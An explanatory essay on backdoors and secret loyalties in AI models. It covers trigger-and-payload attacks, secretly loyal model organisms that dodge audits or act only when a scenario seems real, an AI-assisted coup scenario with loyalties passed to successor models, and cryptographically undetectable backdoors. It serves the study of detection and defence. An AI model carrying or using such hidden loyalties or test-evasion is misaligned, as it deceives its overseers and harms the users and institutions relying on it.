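# Detecting and Removing Backdoors and Secret Loyalties in AI Models

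## What are backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models?

A backdoor is a planted change that makes an AI model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on the rest. The input, or feature of an input, that activates the backdoor is the *trigger*, and the resulting behavior is the *payload*. A secret loyalty is a broader kind of hidden disposition, in which someone has intentionally given a model a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed it. A model with either can pass ordinary tests, because developers produce AI models by training them on examples, and nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by examining the finished model.

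### How training sets a model's behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and it passes through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its *weights*, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. For a whole layer this is $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ the fixed function. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible label if the network sorts images, or a score for each possible next token (a fragment of text) if it is a language model.

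During training, an algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights. It compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers train large models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Pretraining on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on narrower data, such as radiological images, or rewards it for outputs that people prefer. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than pretraining, so many organisations fine-tune models that others pretrained.

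If a conventional program contains a rule that unlocks every account for one password, an engineer who reads enough of the code will find the line that states it. In a trained network, such a rule is spread across many weights that may also serve other purposes, and reading millions of numbers gives little hint of which ones matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still "poorly understood".

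### Triggers and payloads

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first backdoor studies, considers a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier, or downloads a ready-made one, and accepts it if it scores well on test images the customer has kept back. The researchers began with a network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They trained the network on poisoned data, which were extra images with the bright pixel and a false label, and tried all 90 combinations of true and false digits. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. On images with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

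The researchers then moved to American road signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower). The backdoor made the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Each of the three backdoored networks did this for more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker, while their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The customer's acceptance test misses the backdoor because only the attacker knows to put stickers on the test images.

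Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. Without the sticker, the retrained network scored 74.9%, slightly better than one retrained from a network with no backdoor. With the sticker, it scored 61.6%, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. This was a mild test, because the retraining replaced only the last layers and left the earlier ones unchanged.

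Language models give an attacker more options, because the trigger can be any text and the payload can be working code. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write ordinary code unless the request contained a secret phrase. When the phrase was present, the model wrote code that sent web requests to a different host from the one the task named. In a deployed coding assistant, this could leak data to the attacker. Querying the model reveals the redirect only if a prompt happens to contain the phrase.

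The weights that produce the redirect are present whatever the prompt is, and Bulut tried to read them. A script compared each fine-tuned model with the trusted original and made a one-page list of the tokens that the difference affected most. A large language model then read the page and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. But the method found none of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the original weights), and none of 12 whose payload changed a single character of the host name. It also needed the trusted original, and Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

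### From backdoors to secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, contrast a narrow backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed redirect, with a model trained to favour a specific actor, the *principal*, under flexible conditions and with payloads that need not be set in advance. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists nation-states, corporations and AI company executives as possible principals. Under its definition, a secret loyalty must be intentionally caused and undisclosed to operators, auditors and users. A loyalty that a company writes into its published rules for a model is overt, so customers and regulators can object to it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* bases its case for technical defences on this difference, since public scrutiny cannot reach undisclosed loyalties.

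Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model's behaviour was intended. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about its own origins. If that is right, Grok had no secret loyalty as defined here, but users who saw only its answers could not have known this.

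The harm a hidden disposition can do depends on the work people give the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. It describes intelligence analysts who rely on a system that underrates an adversary, policymakers who read slanted briefings, and coding agents that put subtle vulnerabilities into critical infrastructure. How widely a model is used matters as much as what it can access. An intelligence service that plants flaws by hand must work through one codebase at a time, whereas a compromised coding model introduces flaws at every organisation that uses it. A model that helps train other models could also pass its loyalty on to them.

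### The argument about coups

The most detailed account of where this could lead concerns political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems that can replace these people would remove that check. A leader might demand openly obedient systems, but scrutiny could block that, especially in the armed forces, so the paper examines systems whose loyalty is secret.

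In one possible scenario, the head of a leading AI company has sole access to systems that can do AI research and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Few human developers remain to notice, and outside auditors have weaker AI than the company or too little access to the weights and training data. Governments and armies eventually deploy these successors. In the worst case, these systems include military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

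The scenario Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote, and widely deployed in powerful institutions. They make no claim about how many leaders would try it. They thought it would have been very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work took many skilled people, but they expected automated AI research to change this. They focus on loyalties that someone installs deliberately, which they distinguish from the better-known worry that a model might come to deceive its developers as an unintended result of training.

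Would detection keep pace? They leave this open. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* shares their concern but gives several reasons why a planted loyalty should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment:

- Auditors can test for loyalty to named people and states, and the essay puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25.
- A human who directs AI researchers to install a loyalty has to tell them so, probably in plain language, and the company can monitor those messages.
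- A loyalty in one company's model probably does not exist in its competitors' models, so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work.

The training might also have a broader effect than intended. A model trained to favour one ruler could come to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal its loyalty, although the essay finds little sign of this in the experiments so far. The cross-checking defence seems to me the central issue.

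It fails if one company pulls far ahead of the others, which is more likely than not according to the essay. Davidson and colleagues also rate the danger as significantly higher when there is a single leading project.

### Who could install one, and at which stage

Attackers other than company leaders could also plant backdoors or secret loyalties. The threat model in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* covers outside powers, insiders, misaligned AI systems and combinations of them, and Banerjee and Aarne give a similar list. These attackers can reach different stages of a model's production.

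- An outside data poisoner can reach pretraining, because developers gather much of that text from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that, by Banerjee and Aarne's account, entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safeguards. An outsider cannot control whether poisoned data survives filtering or has the intended effect, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) backdoors from this stage did survive clean later training.
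- An insider can also reach the fine-tuning data, most of which is private, and can study the filters that are supposed to catch poison. Executives are a special case, since they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.
- A state can hack into the company, recruit an insider or poison public data. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers, with the diplomatic cost of exposure as the main restraint.
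- Another AI system could tamper with the training of its successor if a company uses it for AI development. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably lacked the ability, but might gain it in the near future.

Anyone who fine-tunes the original developer's finished model for others, or uploads a copy to a public hub, is in the same position as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups as possible attackers, but expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, for whom ransomware and theft pay better.

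### What a defender might be trying to do

Suppose a carmaker has bought the road-sign network from the *BadNets* experiment. Its engineers may want *static detection*, which means determining whether the network has a backdoor without having an example of a sign with the trigger sticker on it. They may want *runtime detection*, which raises an alarm when a particular image is activating the backdoor. Or they may want *mitigation*, which aims to make the car stop at stop signs whether or not anyone has tampered with the network.

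Succeeding at one of these tasks does not mean succeeding at the others. If a static detector correctly flags the network as backdoored, the carmaker still needs a network it can use. Retraining might remove a backdoor that nobody detected, but then nobody learns that the supplier was dishonest. A runtime alarm can protect the car on the road, but it can't detect the backdoor until the trigger appears.

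The defender's task also determines what is possible in theory. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) focuses on runtime detection because earlier cryptographic work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who must judge the model without a particular input. In the mitigation work that the paper reviews, the defender must produce either a clean model or, as a weaker goal, a reliable output for the input at hand.

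A defender's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a defender can send the model inputs and see its outputs, like a customer using it over the internet. With white-box access, the defender can also read the weights and the internal activity (the numbers each layer produces as the model runs). Papers define these terms differently. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, counts the training data and training procedure as part of white-box access and uses "grey-box" for everything between that and black-box access. This difference matters in practice because someone who downloads an open model usually gets the weights without the training data.

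### Why researchers plant the behaviour themselves

An auditor who examines an ordinary model and finds nothing cannot tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, which are models they have given a known hidden behaviour, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. They can then measure how often a method finds the behaviour, and use clean models to measure how often it raises false alarms. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study used such models to show that a backdoor can persist through safety training.

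Lamerton and Roger built the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty, using three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The models' principal was a specific politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action. Otherwise, they behaved like standard assistants. The original Qwen models served as the clean comparison.

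Good results against planted behaviour are informative only to the extent that the planting is realistic, and often it has not been. Abad and colleagues reviewed published defences and found that researchers had evaluated over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of tiny images, and had almost never tested defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. When the reviewers re-ran selected defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed much worse than the original papers had reported.

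## How can a hidden disposition be defined precisely, and what do the definitions miss?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger and its payload, so they can describe it well enough with two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model produces the payload. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and an unchanged clean accuracy, because a drop in clean accuracy would alert the model's owner.

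*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples begin with a meaningless phrase and teach the model to agree with the user instead. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito when the phrase comes first. A working backdoor in these models has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

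The attack success rate credits the backdoor with everything that happens on a triggered input. Some phrases would shift an honest model's answers too, and poisoned training can shift answers on every input. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separate these effects by running a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. In all four cases they measure a margin $g$, which is the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original one. The part of the shift that needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

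$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, no trigger}}).$$

In Gemma-2-9B-IT with a phrase as the trigger, the margin moved by 18.7 in total. The phrase moved the clean model's margin by only 0.5, the poisoned weights had almost no effect without the phrase, and the remaining 18.2 required both. This breakdown describes a backdoor better than the attack success rate does, but calculating it requires a clean model.

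### A shift in probabilities

A model that favours a politician has no single payload to count, since it can help him in many different words. Lamerton and Roger therefore define a narrow secret loyalty through probabilities. It is a measurable increase, relative to a baseline model, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, and it occurs only when the activation condition is present. Write $F_A$ for "the output favours principal $A$" and $c$ for the activation condition. The shift is then

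$$\Delta_A(c) = P_{\text{suspect}}(F_A \mid c) - P_{\text{baseline}}(F_A \mid c).$$

Under the definition, $\Delta_A(c)$ must be clearly above zero, and the same difference without the condition must be close to zero. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a quantity like the interaction $I$, but with probabilities in place of scores. Lamerton and Roger add that someone must have installed the loyalty before deployment, that the model must not reveal it, and that the loyalty must do harm when active.

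The effect of loyalty training should be measured against the original model. In one of the tests, an automated auditor played angry supporters of the politician. The smallest trained model gave loyal-looking responses in 40% of conversations, but the original model of the same size, without that training, did so in 70%. These figures are rough because each model had only 20 conversations. Someone who saw only the trained model's results could have taken the 40% as proof of loyalty, even though the original's rate was higher.

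To describe their models, Lamerton and Roger use three sets of test conversations. In $D^+$ the activation condition is present and the politician is the right one. In $D_c^-$ the politician is right but the condition is absent, and in $D_A^-$ the condition is present but the politician is someone else. If $T(D)$ is the share of conversations in a set in which a judge sees the loyal behaviour, then

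- the *activation rate* is $r = T(D^+)$,
- the *activation selectivity* is $s_c = 1 - T(D_c^-)$,
- the *principal selectivity* is $s_A = 1 - T(D_A^-)$.

Their three main models had activation rates of about 70%, activation selectivities of 97.5% to 98.5% and principal selectivities of 99% to 100%. A fixed-phrase backdoor they trained for comparison activated almost every time.

None of these three metrics subtracts a baseline, so they describe the suspect model rather than its shift from the original model. Calculating $\Delta_A(c)$ requires also running the original model on $D^+$. The selectivities also depend on which near misses the tester thinks to include. A version of the model trained without near-miss examples activated slightly more often, at 77%, but its principal selectivity was only 81%, and its errors were concentrated on politicians who resembled the principal. A test set of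 politicians very unlike the principal could have missed these errors.

### What a rare condition does to testing

An activation rate of 70% sounds easy to notice, but it applies only to conversations that meet the condition. Suppose that one conversation in a million does. If $q$ is that frequency, a random conversation shows the behaviour with probability $qr = 0.000001 \times 0.7$, and the chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss it is

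$$(1 - qr)^n \approx e^{-qrn}.$$

With a million tests, the chance of missing the loyalty is $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.50. The tester needs about 4.3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would still need about 3 million if the model acted on the condition every time. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 70 activations daily.

A tester must also recognise the behaviour when it appears. Among 4.3 million random conversations, a tester should expect about three real activations. A judge that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand would add about 4,300 false alarms, which someone would have to sort through.

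Some knowledge of the condition greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If one in a hundred of a tester's prompts meets the condition, about 430 tests are enough. Imperfect selectivity also helps, because the model sometimes misfires on prompts that nearly meet the condition. If these near misses were a hundred times as common as the real condition and the model misfired on 2% of them, misfires would outnumber real activations by almost three to one, and each could give the tester a lead.

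These figures assume that the model behaves the same in a test as in any other conversation. The activation conditions Lamerton and Roger gave their automated auditor included evidence that the scenario was real and not a researcher's probe. If a model reliably applied such a condition, $q$ would be zero in every test it recognised, and running more of those tests would not reveal the disposition.

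### Intent, secrecy and breadth

The formula for $\Delta_A(c)$ would give the same result whether someone planted a preference or it arose by accident. The definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* separates the two cases by requiring intent as well as non-disclosure.

If a definition of secret loyalty depends on intent and disclosure, no test of the model alone can establish that it is met, because intent and disclosure are facts about people. Suppose two companies release models with identical weights that favour the same government, but one company documents the preference and the other hides it. Only the second company's model has a secret loyalty, and the company could end the secrecy by publishing a document, without changing the weights. An investigator also needs training data, access logs, messages or witnesses.

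*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a related distinction between the origin and the content of a motivation that a model hides from its developers. An attacker may have inserted the motivation, or training may have produced it by accident. In either case, it may or may not be loyalty to a particular principal. A model could therefore be loyal to its maker without anyone intending it. Such a model does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, but a customer would have much the same reason to worry about it.

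*A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes dispositions that meet the definition along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to the model continuously assessing context. *Action breadth* ranges from an action fixed in advance to actions the model chooses using its own judgment. A password backdoor is at the narrow end of both dimensions.

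| Disposition | What activates it | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Password backdoor | A fixed phrase | One fixed action, such as sending a web request to the wrong host |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Signs that a user holds extreme views that would help the principal | Encourages harmful action, in words that suit the conversation |
| Password-activated loyalty | A fixed phrase | Whatever it judges best for the principal |
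| Broad secret loyalty | Any situation it judges favourable | Whatever it judges best for the principal |

The narrow loyalty, the kind Lamerton and Roger built, lies between the extremes. The model has to interpret what a user believes, not just match a phrase, but the type of harm is fixed in advance.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad secret loyalty is different in kind from a standard backdoor. A backdoor attacker specifies a behaviour, whereas an attacker who instils a broad loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. The model must then represent who the principal is and what they want, notice opportunities, and weigh the risk of exposure. This would give defenders new things to look for, such as signs that a model is considering an action it does not take. I find this reasoning plausible, but it describes what a capable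 model would need to do, without measurements of a model doing it.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender cannot, in general, find a backdoor by searching the training data for examples that do not belong, a method that would avoid questions of intent. They define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns 1 or 0, such as "this image contains cat ears". "This image contains the trigger" is also a feature under this definition, and the defender cannot tell that it was planted without assuming something about the data or the attack.

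Two demonstrations support the argument. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on these images was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Someone checking the poisoned images would have found only correctly labelled cats wearing hats. In the other, the researchers left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Most definitions would count the tennis ball as a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it.

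Every defence therefore rests on some assumption, stated or not, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common ones:

- Poisoned and clean examples look different in the network's internal activity. Attackers who know about the defence have designed attacks that avoid this.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. A hat need not.
- Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones. Poisoned images that keep their correct labels can break this assumption.
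- The features a model needs for good accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. In real data, many useful features are rare.

They propose a different assumption, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's expected performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example,

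$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some point, because the model does badly on triggered inputs when trained without poisoned examples and well when trained with them. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly on random halves of the data. They then removed the most suspicious images (usually 10% of the total) and trained a new network on the rest. In one case, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. In all eight, accuracy on triggered images ended above 83%. The assumption failed at first for one attack with 5% poisoned data. Half the dataset already contained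 so much poison that adding more made no difference, which left the measured strength close to zero. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem.

These results are good on small images, but the procedure requires too much computation to use on a large language model. The approach also removes images that share a strong feature regardless of who put it there, so the defender loses good data if the feature is natural.

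Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their setting, a fair coin decides whether a model's training data is clean or an attacker has replaced a fraction $\gamma$ of it. A detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and guesses which happened. They call it an $\alpha$-error detector if it is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ for every permitted combination of clean data and attack. Random guessing gives $\alpha = 1/2$.

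They prove that if training examples can take infinitely many values, and clean and poisoned data may overlap even slightly, no detector can guarantee anything better than $1/2$, even if it sees the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. With finitely many possible values, a guarantee requires a training set whose size grows at least with the square root of the number of possible examples. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has $256^{784}$ possible values, or about $10^{1888}$, so the guarantee would require more than $10^{900}$ training images unless the permitted overlap is vanishingly small.

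The theorem rules out a detector that works for every combination of data and attack. A detector may still work well on some combinations, and if the defender knows which attack to expect, detection becomes an ordinary statistical test. Other theoretical work relies on explicit assumptions about the attacker, such as a randomly drawn trigger. The theorem is also separate from the cryptographic results, in which finding the backdoor would take an infeasible amount of computation.

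Pichler and colleagues also object that results for almost all the defences they looked at are reported only for backdoored models, so we don't know how often these defences would wrongly flag a clean one. Natural features easily act as triggers, so I would not assume that such false alarms are rare.

### Two suspicious models in public use

Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views shows how the definitions apply to a model whose history outsiders do not know. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, gave his influence as a reason, and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*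 (eNCA) describes a test by the news agency AFP in which Grok looked up Musk's posts before saying whether humans should colonise Mars.

A request for the model's own opinion is the obvious candidate for an activation condition. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several broader searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides. But these are single runs, and nobody in these accounts measured an activation rate or had a baseline, which would have required a version of Grok 4 without the disposition. It is also debatable whether looking up a person's opinion advances that person's interests, though adopting it might.

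Secrecy is also doubtful. Any user could open the list of Grok's searches, and when Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), the text contained nothing about Musk. But xAI had not published a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

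The remaining question is whether anyone intended the behavior. Willison had guessed that it came from the model's knowledge of its own origins, and xAI later gave the same explanation. The company also added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. I think the innocent explanation is more likely, because a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to leave the searches visible. The new instruction doesn't rule out intent, though, because it might work equally well whether it was suppressing a trained preference or correcting a mistaken inference.

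In the second case, a user could easily overlook the harm. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The security firm's researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as who the code was for or where the client was based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variants. A language model then graded the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at judging whether code was vulnerable on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

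When the prompt had no added detail, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as a relative increase of almost 50%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the refusals.

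Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result on insecure code, because it reports the rate for that one scenario and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. This objection seems fair to me. Each variant received 250 responses, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 variants, some will look bad by chance. CrowdStrike says that several variants, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount, but it describes no correction for the number of comparisons. I would accept that mentioning these subjects has some effect on code security, but I would put little weight on its exact size.

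CrowdStrike tested the suspect model, DeepSeek-R1, with and without a possible trigger, which covers two of the four cases that Zeng and colleagues compare. It had no clean version of DeepSeek-R1 to test for the other two. It also tested models from Western companies, which almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, but those models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in many other ways.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training for this purpose taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. If so, the company intended the political training but not the vulnerabilities. A model has a secret loyalty if someone intentionally caused it to advance an actor's interests, and this definition doesn't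 settle how to classify a model whose refusals were intended but whose flawed code was not. An attacker who wanted to harm these groups could have produced the same 27.2%, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the flaws were intended.

### What the definitions leave out

The most common practical difficulty is the lack of a clean model to compare against. Lamerton and Roger could compare their models with the original Qwen because they had done the fine-tuning themselves. If someone poisons a model during pretraining, no clean version may exist, and the previous release may also be poisoned. A tester can instead compare principals within one model, by checking whether it treats politician A better than politician B in matched conversations. But a model may treat two politicians differently because its training text did, so a gap between them is weaker evidence than a gap between two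 models.

The definitions also assume that a tester can tell whether the condition $c$ is present. This is trivial when $c$ is a fixed phrase. For a broad loyalty, $c$ is something like "the model judges that acting now would help the principal and that nobody will notice", so a tester cannot build $D^+$ without predicting the model's judgment. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that working through a list of plausible principals is also laborious, because checking each name takes many varied conversations, whereas checking a suspected trigger takes one run.

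The activation rate can also miss harm that appears only across many outputs, because it depends on a judge who says yes or no to each conversation. Lamerton and Roger's rules told their judge to count a response as no evidence of loyalty if it encouraged a user's support for the politician but proposed nothing extreme. That suited the behaviour they had planted. But a different model could praise one party's policies a little more warmly in every conversation, or recommend one supplier slightly too often, and score zero on such a test while influencing far more people.

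Graded bias of this kind can take a great deal of testing to find, even though it is not rare and the calculation for rare triggers does not apply to it. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain supplier in 50% of suitable cases and the suspect model does so in 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 39,000 answers from each model, each of which would look reasonable on its own.

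## Can a backdoor be hidden from anyone who inspects the model?

An auditor who samples a model's answers can easily miss behaviour that rarely appears. Inspecting the weights may not reveal it either, even though whatever produces the behaviour must be somewhere in them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible examination of the weights will find, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

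Their example is a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank wants to know whether the classifier has such a weakness.

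### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definition compares an honest way of producing a classifier with a dishonest one, and adds a procedure for using the secret.

- *Train* is the honest procedure. It learns from examples and returns a classifier $h$, which answers $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (reject).
- *Backdoor* is the dishonest procedure. It learns from the same kind of examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a key $k$.
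- *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$.

The altered input must stay close to the original, and it must reverse the classifier's answer:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The alteration is the trigger, and the reversed answer is the payload. The backdoor counts as undetectable only if it also meets a condition on how $\tilde h$ looks to someone without the key.

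Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many different classifiers. Suppose that a tester $A$ receives one classifier, made by either *Train* or *Backdoor*, and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The tester's *advantage* is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right|.$$

A tester that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if every feasible tester has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the key. A tester is feasible if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The advantage stays negligible even if the tester examines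 any feasible number of freshly made classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues then distinguish three properties:

- A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if the two procedures are indistinguishable to testers with black-box access.
- It is *white-box undetectable* if they remain indistinguishable to testers with white-box access.
- It is *non-replicable* if seeing altered inputs does not help anyone to make new ones. An applicant who has bought ten cleaned profiles from Snoogle is then no better at cleaning an eleventh than someone who has only the classifier.

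If a backdoored classifier were noticeably less accurate than one without a backdoor, the bank could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. An undetectable backdoor therefore barely reduces accuracy, and inputs that activate it almost never occur in ordinary data.

### Any classifier, if the tester can only query it

By the first theorem, if one-way functions exist, then for any training procedure *Train* there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

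One-way functions make digital signatures possible. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. In the proof, the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find a difference, so querying the classifier does not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because seeing a signature on one input does not help anyone sign another.

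The proof does not guarantee that the classifier's signature check is hidden, so an expert who reads the weights may well notice it. But even with the weights, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers disagree. The bank could learn that its classifier has a backdoor and still be unable to demonstrate it. A scanner that works by reconstructing the trigger would therefore fail.

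Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can modify any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, no longer changes its weights. Retraining would not remove the backdoor, but a buyer who noticed that the weights stayed the same would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Secrets in random weights

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 theorems achieve it only for networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never changes. One such method, *random Fourier features*, produces classifiers of the form

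$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, each $b_i$ is a random shift, and training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer runs this method faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers.

The proof relies on the difficulty of telling apart two kinds of random points in a space with many dimensions. The points either come from an ordinary normal distribution or lie close to a stack of thin, evenly spaced layers, which mathematicians call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction in which the layers are stacked can detect them easily, but to everyone else the points look like ordinary noise. Earlier work had shown that an efficient way to tell the two cases apart would also give an efficient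 quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust that this lattice problem is hard, and they use it as the basis for encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers.

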